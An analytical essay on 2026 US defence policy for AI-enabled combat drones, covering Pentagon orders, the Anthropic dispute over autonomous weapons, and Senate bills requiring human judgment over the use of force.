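Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Kendall had made a similar point about training in July. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said, recommending simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

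Exercises can lead pilots to trust the software too much as easily as too little, so training should be another good use for the wrong requests that testers could plant to measure how well pilots check. But an airman who has come to trust the software still needs an order from a superior before letting it do more.

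## Pentagon orders of 2026 and the dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons

In 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued several orders to get AI into the armed forces faster. None of the published orders changes which armed aircraft need senior review or mentions the CCA programme, but they put more pressure on the officials who apply the rules. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of commercial AI also led to a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over whether software is reliable enough to choose targets.

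### The January strategy

On 9 January Hegseth signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three memoranda that day, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes as a single "AI-first" agenda in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy starts seven projects with monthly progress reports, and three of them relate to air combat. Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting with AI. Ender's Foundry improves simulation, where agents like those in the X-62A get nearly all their practice. Agent Network develops AI agents for running a battle, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

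The strategy is mainly about speed, and it does not mention human judgment over the use of force or Directive 3000.09. Hegseth writes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intended. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the question is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors". The strategy does not distinguish between software that drafts plans and software that decides whether a radar contact is an airliner, although imperfect alignment is much easier to accept in the first, where an officer can throw away a bad draft.

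The strategy's passage on "blockers" could affect aircraft. It lists testing and certification among the things that slow the department, and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements". Senior review of autonomous weapons is one such requirement, because a Pentagon directive requires it, not a law. Read literally, the strategy lets the board waive that review for an armed jet, although Directive 3000.09 allows only the deputy secretary to do so, in cases of urgent military need. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

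The passage seems meant for more ordinary paperwork, such as permission to run software on military networks, and the directive's own procedure would probably take precedence. But Hegseth did not add a line exempting weapons reviews.

Hegseth also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If such a model were part of an autonomous weapon, each replacement would probably count as a substantial change to the algorithms, and the weapon would have to restart senior review. Some retesting could be quick: at ten seconds per contact, a model would process 3,000 recorded radar contacts in a little over eight hours. Flight tests and senior officials' approval would take far longer. Monthly updates suit an office assistant, but the Pentagon could not update a weapon that often without cutting the reviews short.

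### The president's June order

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09. In its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promises "clear lines of accountability", but the memorandum ties commanders' accountability mainly to censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears in the memorandum once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The memorandum does not specify what a person must decide before a weapon fires.

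The order's definition of "controllable" could still restrict an armed drone. The order requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Like the directive's existing rule on deactivation, this requirement is hard to meet once a drone has lost its radio link. The revised directive has to be consistent with the order, so its drafters will have to decide whether limits that engineers set before take-off are enough to meet the definition.

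The order also requires agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. For drones this is partly a safety rule. It stops Collins or Shield AI from retraining its CCA mission software and sending the new version to the aircraft without approval, which would leave the Air Force flying software it had not tested. The order also bars suppliers from keeping a remote off switch, even for emergencies, so the government needs its own.

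Opinions of the order differ. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive, told Breaking Defense that "there's a lot more continuity here than change". The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the revised directive could radically change the American approach. Horowitz seems right about the order itself, which does not change any category of weapon or remove any reviewer. The law firm's warning is about the revised directive, which the Pentagon does not appear to have published.

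As CSIS points out, the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A yearly review is sensible because it lets the rules keep up with the technology. But a jet could start development under one version and come up for its fielding review under the third or fourth, which would make it somewhat harder for its makers to know what evidence to collect.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

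On 25 June Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance all the services share on choosing and attacking targets. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an explainer by the software company SoftwareSeni, the Pentagon approved the new text in April without announcing it, and only the 2018 edition is public.

The explainer describes a commander who supervises AI target recommendations, watches for civilians and can veto an attack, sometimes within seconds. It also describes a shift from people starting strikes to people monitoring strikes that AI has started. These arrangements differ because a human who approves recommendations is "in the loop", while one who can only veto strikes is "on the loop". The explainer is a company blog's account of a news report, so it is weak evidence of which arrangement the doctrine contains.

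If commanders have only a veto, the doctrine could conflict with Directive 3000.09 once an armed drone is involved. For example, software on the ground might pick an enemy fighter as a target and send it to a CCA, which would attack because no commander objected in time. If reviewers treated the software and the CCA as one weapon, it would need senior review unless it was used only for defense. Doctrine tells commanders how to use the weapons they have. It cannot approve a weapon, but it could lead commanders to ask for more weapons of this kind.

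Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the line falls between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling the kill chain". The distinction is good in theory, but if a commander almost never uses her veto, the AI is controlling the kill chain, however doctrine describes her role.

### New offices for drones

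On 29 June Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the manager power over budgets, purchases, technical standards and safety certification for most military drones. The manager decides when a drone is ready for mass production and can halt a system's fielding.

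CCA appears to fall outside this portfolio. The memo covers aerial drones in groups 1 to 3, which weigh at most 1,320 pounds, and excludes current major acquisition programmes. It does not name CCA, but Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) interprets it as excluding those jets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* reports that CCA stays with its existing acquisition executives.

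The exclusion has two weak points. First, the portfolio also includes autonomy and swarming software, with no weight limit, and the Air Force buys CCA mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls it "software sold separately". The exception for major programmes probably protects that software as long as it counts as part of CCA, but the manager still coordinates data and interface standards with the excepted programmes, which could affect how mission software connects to the jets. Second, the secretary or deputy secretary may add any system to the portfolio, so either could move CCA into it.

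The manager does not get a vote in senior review. The under secretary for policy still runs policy on autonomy but must coordinate policy on unmanned systems with the manager. For drones in the portfolio, the manager also now decides whether to start formal development, and senior officials must have approved any autonomous weapon by then. The memo therefore gives the official who wants the drone quickly a say in the schedule but leaves the approval to others, which is roughly how it should be.

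On 30 September, Hegseth announced a larger change, a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities" and needs legislation from Congress. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who had been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

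The two men sent out their deadlines in a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance goes to the joint force, and the services get directions on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Project Agincourt confers with Congress about powers over acquisition and other service-like authorities |
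| 7 January 2027 | The Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | The command reaches initial operational capability |

If Congress does not pass a law, the memo adds, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Neither the September announcement nor the reported memo puts the command in charge of CCA or gives it any part in approving weapons. The memo describes the command's mission as "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and it is debatable whether a jet at about $28 million fits that description. The phrase "service-like authorities" matters more, because under Directive 3000.09 the service that wants a weapon makes the first judgment about whether it needs senior review. A command that developed its own drones would presumably make that judgment itself, and Hegseth is creating this one to get drones into use quickly. Congress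 could address this fairly easily by having someone outside the command check that judgment.

### Anthropic's limit and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the fullest neutral account of what followed. Anthropic said the military used its models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. News reports then linked Claude to the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about the Pentagon's use of Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict that use.

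The Pentagon asked Anthropic and other AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". In his January strategy, Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy for the military but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

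Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He did not argue that such weapons are wrong in themselves, and better systems could make his objection about reliability out of date. Kendall's view, that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, also depends on performance, but Amodei was describing the present and Kendall a future condition.

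The Pentagon holds that the government decides which lawful uses to make of a tool. The January strategy requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Trump's June order adds the concern that somebody could cut off the supply of AI during a conflict, and it repeatedly invokes the constitutional chain of command. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass laws that bind a defense secretary, but neither has much control over a company's usage policy. According to CNN, Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic".

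The Pentagon's argument about authority has considerable merit, since a pilot should not have to wonder whether a supplier in San Francisco approves of her mission. But it does not answer Amodei's argument, because a use can be lawful and still unwise. US policy does not ban weapons that select their own targets, so "all lawful purposes" includes them, whether or not a given model can tell a fighter from an airliner. The Pentagon's own directive leaves that question to testers and senior reviewers. Both sides could have agreed that nobody should field an unreliable weapon and still have fought over who gets to judge its reliability.

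According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was also about a use that may not have existed.

### The blacklisting and the courts

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors and suppliers from working with it, allowing up to six months to move to other products.

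These measures went much further than ending the contract. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, since it had deals with three other AI companies. Designating Anthropic a supply risk also put pressure on firms that had no part in the dispute. The designation makes some sense if officials really feared that Anthropic would disable software during an operation, but a refusal that the company had announced beforehand is weaker evidence of that danger.

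On 9 March, Anthropic filed a complaint in a federal district court in California and a separate petition in the federal appeals court in Washington. The California judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April, the Washington court denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service describes this denial as undoing the injunction, but that may be too strong, because appeals from the California court go to a different circuit.

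Both rulings were interim and did not settle whether the government's measures were lawful. The dispute continued in June, when The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* linked it to the clause in Trump's order that stops vendors from disabling military AI. The order also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Pentagon's position towards Anthropic had thus become presidential policy towards all vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) traced proposed limits in the Senate's defence bill to the same dispute.

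### Language models and the agents that fly aircraft

Claude and the software that flew the X-62A both use machine learning, but they have little else in common. A general-purpose language model learns mostly by predicting text, and its makers then train it further to give useful answers, while a dogfighting agent learns one job by trial and error.

| | Dogfighting agent | General-purpose language model |
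|---|---|---|
| Training | Simulated fights with a score | Vast amounts of text, then feedback on its answers and actions |
| Input | Numbers for position, speed and attitude | Text, and often images |
| Output | Throttle and control settings, many times a second | Text, or instructions to other software, usually over seconds |
| Where it runs | On the aircraft | Usually in a data centre, over a link |
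| Typical mistake | A manoeuvre that scores well but that no squadron wants | A false statement in confident prose |
| How to test it | Many simulated versions of its one job | Separately for each job that people give it |

A language model would make a poor fighter pilot because it would respond too slowly. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent acted fifty times a second. If a language model took two seconds to respond, it would miss a hundred of those actions, and two jets closing at 600 metres per second would be 1.2 kilometres nearer.

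A language model could help with slower tasks, such as summarising intelligence about a contact, ranking targets or recommending an attack, where a two-second delay would hardly matter at long range. Human control matters most in these tasks. A model in a headquarters could therefore influence whom a CCA shoots at without being aboard, and the Agent Network project is looking for AI help with this sort of work.

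### What carries over to combat aircraft

Amodei's judgment that frontier models are unreliable is not evidence about the mission software that flies a CCA. Shield AI's software might be better than a frontier model at recognising an enemy fighter, because its developers can train and test it for that one job, or worse, because it lacks broader knowledge. But the standard behind his judgment applies to both kinds of software. Anyone who wants software to choose targets should first show that it can do so reliably in the conditions where it will fight.

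The limit on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic would not have ruled out the July missile shot from a CCA, in which an operator chose the target and ordered the drone to fire. The Air Force promises that only a person will decide when a CCA releases a weapon, which is at least as strict for these aircraft as Anthropic's limit. But the Air Force can change its own promise, whereas a limit in a contract would have lasted until Anthropic agreed to drop it.

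A CCA supplier that refused to let its software choose targets would have less bargaining power than Anthropic did, because the Air Force could load another supplier's software instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that two competing software suites have each flown both companies' jets, and that Anduril's YFQ-44A flew under two systems in a single flight.

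It is also unclear whether mission software for a drone counts as "AI services" under the January strategy. Suppose it does, and a supplier's tests show that its software identifies aircraft well in clear conditions but badly under jamming. The supplier asks for a contract that rules out unsupervised target selection. The Pentagon could call this a usage restriction, which the strategy forbids. It could also call it an operating limit, like the maximum speed at which an aircraft can safely release a missile, which nobody sees as usurping the chain of command.

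Treating it as an operating limit would be far better. The supplier would give its test results to the senior reviewers, who could enforce the limit or lift it when the software improved, and the government would keep the final decision. This would work only if suppliers were willing to report bad results about their own products. After what happened to Anthropic, some may prefer not to put their doubts in writing.

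## Congress and the 2026 bills on human judgment in the use of force

A limit in a supplier's contract lasts only as long as the contract, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress. A law would be harder to change. In June 2026 several senators introduced bills that would legally require human judgment over weapons, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version into its annual defence bill. None of these measures had become law by 8 December.

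### What the Pentagon already has to report

Each year's National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy, and the last three require the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees certain things about autonomous weapons:

- under the fiscal 2024 act, any change to Directive 3000.09, within 30 days;
- under the fiscal 2025 act, which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, in a yearly report through 2029;
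- under the fiscal 2026 act, any waiver of the directive's senior review.

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025, after the House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The leaders of the two armed services committees had negotiated the final text without a formal conference committee. In such talks, negotiators can drop a provision without a vote on it if only one chamber wants it.

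The reporting duties help Congress find out what the Pentagon has done, but they set no standard for the weapons. They also depend on the directive's categories. If the Air Force classifies a CCA as semi-autonomous, it has no approval or waiver to report, even if the "specific" target groups it gives the drone are fairly loosely defined.

### The bills of June 2026

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June. Trump ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 the next day. On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. The same day, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending and armed services panels, introduced the *Responsible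 Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9 on 11 June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill's section on autonomous weapons largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The Republican majority accepted the section into the draft, which became *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

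| | Kelly's S. 4682 | HALO Act | Senate committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or attack targets | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Supervision | Operators can supervise, "when appropriate given system design" | A designated commander keeps control over the use of force | Operators can supervise |
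| Stopping an attack | People can intervene, with the same qualification | The weapon stops if it cannot keep to its limits; operators can disable all functions | People can intervene or end the attack |
| Manual control | A fail-safe for jamming and similar trouble, with the same qualification | No separate rule, but a drone that loses its link may not pick new targets | A fail-safe that enables manual control |
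| Targeting records | Data, decision logic and operators' actions | The same | Data and logic |
| Testing | The Pentagon's test director certifies weapons that can fight unsupervised | Realistic tests, including civilian activity | The test director checks weapons against adaptive enemies |
| Prohibited uses | None listed | Removing people from nuclear decisions; several kinds of profiling and tracking | Launching nuclear weapons; lethal force without appropriate human judgment; monitoring people in the US |
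| Incident reports | Central repository, including near misses | Central repository | Central repository, including near misses |
| Waivers | None | None | The Coons-Reed bill lets an official waive updated legal reviews |

The waiver in the Coons-Reed bill covers weapons deployed for a real conflict or a "compelling national interest". It lets the official delay an updated legal review "for longer than one year". This is presumably a drafting error for "no longer than", since the same sentence describes the waiver as temporary.

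The House passed its defence bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the bill orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, which leaves more of the wording to the Pentagon than the Senate text does. An update could usefully cover software used at a headquarters to recommend targets, because Directive 3000.09 covers such software only if reviewers treat it as part of a weapon. The HALO Act has a similar gap because it applies to weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets but exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify possible targets. Kelly's bill applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon operates, so it would cover the headquarters software as well as much software unrelated to weapons.

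### What "ultimate human responsibility" requires

Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator "to exercise informed human agency". The person must be able to understand the weapon's situation, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure it obeys the law. This definition is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the word "informed" makes it similar to Horowitz and Scharre's test of an informed and conscious decision.

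The phrase "when appropriate given system design" appears four times and qualifies every requirement that a person be able to supervise, stop or take over the weapon. The list of design rules also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". If the Air Force built a drone that could not receive an order to stop, it could argue that stopping was not appropriate given the drone's design.

Kelly probably needed some qualification like this, because a strict rule would have banned missiles that can't be recalled after launch. That reason applies to a missile that flies for 39 seconds, but not to a jet that might patrol for hours. Limiting the exception to munitions already in flight would allow the missiles without exempting the aircraft.

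The rule on manual control requires a fail-safe that lets people take over when an enemy is jamming the system. A CCA has no pilot aboard, so people would have to take over by radio, which the jamming has cut off. A second link might help, but otherwise engineers can offer at most a drone that holds fire and flies home.

Schiff's bill, the HALO Act, would require a "designated commander" to be accountable for every engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed, and to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For a CCA, that could be a general hundreds of miles away who has never seen the radar track. The general could comply by approving a class of engagements that morning, which is about as much human judgment as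 the directive already requires.

The HALO Act would exempt fewer semi-autonomous weapons from senior review than Directive 3000.09 does, which matters a lot for CCAs. The directive exempts those whose makers do not intend them to have an autonomous mode, while Schiff's bill would exempt only those "without capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". Under the bill, a jet whose software could choose its own targets would need review even if the Air Force had promised never to use that function.

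The committee bill prohibits lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as Bloomberg Law quotes it. How strict that limit is depends on the definition of "appropriate". The Coons-Reed bill provides two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to people if they fail, and level 2 is for weapons that pose moderate to high risk. A CCA with missiles would be at level 2. The levels classify weapons by danger and do not specify what an operator has to know or decide before the drone fires.

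### Who would review the weapons

The HALO Act keeps the directive's senior reviewers, three before development and three before fielding. The Coons-Reed bill changes the review considerably. The under secretary for research and engineering, who also sets up Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, would verify the weapon at both stages and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The Arms Control Association describes the committee text as codifying the existing review, but if the committee kept the Coons-Reed arrangement, the law would require fewer officials to agree than the directive does.

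Kelly would give the job to the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. This seems the best choice, since the office does not develop or buy the weapons it judges. Before the Pentagon fielded any weapon that could fight unsupervised, the director would have to commission "red team" attacks on it, including jamming and spoofing, and certify the results. The director would also have to publish testing standards within 18 months, which would give engineers and allied air forces some idea of what reviewers expect. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office might approve weapons on too little evidence, or take so long that commanders pressed to bypass it.

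The bills also differ on what happens when the software changes. Kelly's bill requires retesting after "any significant software update". The Coons-Reed bill makes each verification valid for three years and extends it to any "substantially similar variant". That term could cover Lockheed's two AlphaDogfight agents, which were separated by a day of training but were not equally good at staying above the altitude floor. The bill requires tests after later changes to confirm that safety features still work, so the second agent would still undergo some testing, but it might not need a new decision by a senior official.

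### A CCA with a target area and no link

Suppose an operator sends a CCA to a stretch of sea 40 kilometres across, with permission to attack enemy fighters there for the next 20 minutes. Jamming cuts the link after five minutes. The drone then detects two contacts the operator has never seen, and its software labels them hostile.

An area is not a "specific target group", so a drone that picks targets inside it is acting as an autonomous weapon. The committee bill requires such a weapon to allow supervision and intervention, and nobody can do either once the link has failed. If the bill keeps Kelly's qualifications, the Air Force could argue that the limits on time and area the operator set beforehand are the appropriate form of control for a drone likely to face jamming. Without the qualifications, the drone would probably have to hold fire.

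The Coons-Reed bill suggests that autonomous weapons should hold fire when no one is monitoring them, because it requires personnel to "consistently monitor" them once deployed. But it has an exception for weapons that no one continuously monitors. The defense secretary must first complete the review and find the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary then notifies the defense committees, and the exception takes effect unless one of them objects within 30 days.

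This is close to Kendall's view that AI should decide once it decides better than people. The exception rightly requires a comparison with supervised weapons, but it has two flaws. First, the bill's section on continuing tests covers only systems under the general policy, so it would not cover a weapon that receives the exception. The drones with the least supervision could therefore get the least testing after approval. Second, the committees' power to object is legally doubtful. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a single chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision, and a single committee has an even weaker claim to that power. The Pentagon might still respect an objection, since it depends on those committees for its budget.

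One clause of the HALO Act requires uncrewed weapons to be designed so that, if communications are degraded or lost, they do not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. This restores the rule that Hicks's 2023 directive dropped, and extends it from semi-autonomous weapons to autonomous ones.

| After losing its link, the CCA ... | Senate committee text, read with its two models | HALO Act |
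|---|---|---|
| Holds fire and returns | Permitted | Permitted |
| Attacks an aircraft the operator had already selected | Probably permitted | Permitted, within its set limits |
| Picks a new target inside the area and time limit | Unclear; permitted if the special exception applies | Forbidden |
| Picks a new target after the 20 minutes are up | Forbidden without new operator input, under the Coons-Reed design rule | Forbidden |
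| Shoots at a missile heading for a crewed fighter | Unclear, because the defensive exemption is for operator-supervised weapons | Unclear, because of a badly worded exemption |

The HALO Act's exemption is limited to cases where death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result and nobody has time to authorise each shot. It applies to systems used only against incoming munitions "or" to "unmanned aircraft systems". As written, this could exempt drones themselves, including a CCA that shoots at another uncrewed jet, though Schiff presumably meant systems that defend against drones.

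The Senate text lets the Pentagon decide the main question, which is whether a jammed drone may attack a contact that no person has selected. The HALO Act's rule would reduce combat power somewhat, but a pilot could still select particular aircraft as targets before the link failed. I think a statute should include that rule, with a clearer exception for shooting down missiles.

### The case for a statute

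Supporters can point to how easily the current rules change, since the lost-link rule disappeared in 2023 without a public vote. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to put guardrails in the fiscal 2027 act so that the Pentagon upholds safety, ethics and its legal obligations.

Another reason is accountability. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told reporters that Congress was responding to a fear that autonomous weapons might kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Kelly's bill would not fully prevent this, because it requires that some commander or operator be able to exercise responsibility but does not require a record of who that is. The HALO Act requires such a record, which would also show what that person did.

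The records could be the most useful part of the bills. A neural network's "decision logic" is hard to write down because it consists of millions of numbers. But a CCA can store the radar track, the label the software gave that track, the request sent to the operator and the time the operator took to answer. Investigators could then see that an operator had approved a shot in two seconds. The records would survive the loss of the drone if it had sent them over the link or the operator's console had kept a copy.

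Kelly's incident repository would add to this evidence. The Pentagon would have to report cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". Each time a pilot rightly refused a drone's request, the repository would record an error that human approval had caught. Over a few years, these records would provide better evidence about the value of a human in the loop than anything now public, although Congress would receive them in classified briefings.

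### Could human control become a formality?

An operator can satisfy a law on human control by pressing "approve" every time. None of the three Senate bills sets a minimum decision time or limits how many drones one person may supervise. Holding operators accountable may not help much, since it made no significant difference to the airline pilots in the false fire-warning experiment.

This objection is strong against a law that only requires a person to be present, but weaker against one that requires tests of what the person adds. The HALO Act comes closest to requiring such tests. Under the Act, tests "may include" how operators respond, to make sure that they have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the software's recommendations. Changing "may" to "shall" would improve the bill more than adding another definition. Testers could, for example, plant wrong requests to see whether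 operators reject them.

Kelly's bill requires regular assessments of operators' ability to identify targets manually, so that they can work when the automation fails. This skill also makes their approval a better safeguard, because an operator who can no longer identify an aircraft herself has little basis for doubting the software.

### Would a law slow or freeze useful weapons?

The opposite objection is that a statute would delay weapons that American pilots need. This objection has some merit because the Coons-Reed bill requires review before prototyping, earlier than the directive does. Officials might therefore have to examine a drone's design before engineers know much about what it can do.

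Retesting could be an even bigger burden. At the X-62A's pace of about three flights a month, if engineers made a significant update every month and restarted the count each time, they would have three flights for each version. By the same arithmetic as before, three clean flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. Testers would therefore have to rely mostly on simulation, fly many more aircraft or update the software less often. Less frequent updates seem acceptable for software that chooses targets but probably not for minor changes to navigation, so a lot depends on how the Pentagon interprets "significant".

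The HALO Act could have the most abrupt effect. About a year after enactment, the Pentagon would have to "immediately cease all use" of any covered weapon that the secretary could not certify as compliant. But the same section requires a justification for "continued use" of such weapons while the Pentagon fixes them, and another section requires reports on noncompliant weapons still in the field. Commanders would need to know whether continued use was allowed before they grounded a squadron or switched off a ship's defences.

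A law seems less likely to freeze technology in place than some fear, because Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year since 1961 and so has a regular chance to correct a bad rule. The committee bill would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and the Arms Control Association describes it as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. A stable law could help developers, who otherwise have to work under a directive that may change every year.

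### Where the bills stood in December

The House Armed Services Committee released the final House text of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 8 December 2026. Smith reports that the text runs to 4,110 pages and that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day (*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Neither chamber had passed it yet.

The two chambers also disagreed about how to pass the defence measures. Senate leaders wanted to combine them with a bill to fund the government, which was due to run out of money on Friday 11 December. House leaders released a funding bill without them, and some House Republicans opposed any giant year-end package, according to *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill* (Rosenberg, 2026).

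The first two titles of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and on research and testing, list sections on autonomy for uncrewed ships and on autonomous defences against small drones, but no section heading in them mentions human judgment in the use of force. The Senate's rules may still have survived the negotiations, because Coons and Reed wrote theirs as an addition to acquisition law, which defence acts usually cover in a later title. Even if the rules are in the bill, they will not bind the Pentagon until both chambers pass it and it becomes law.
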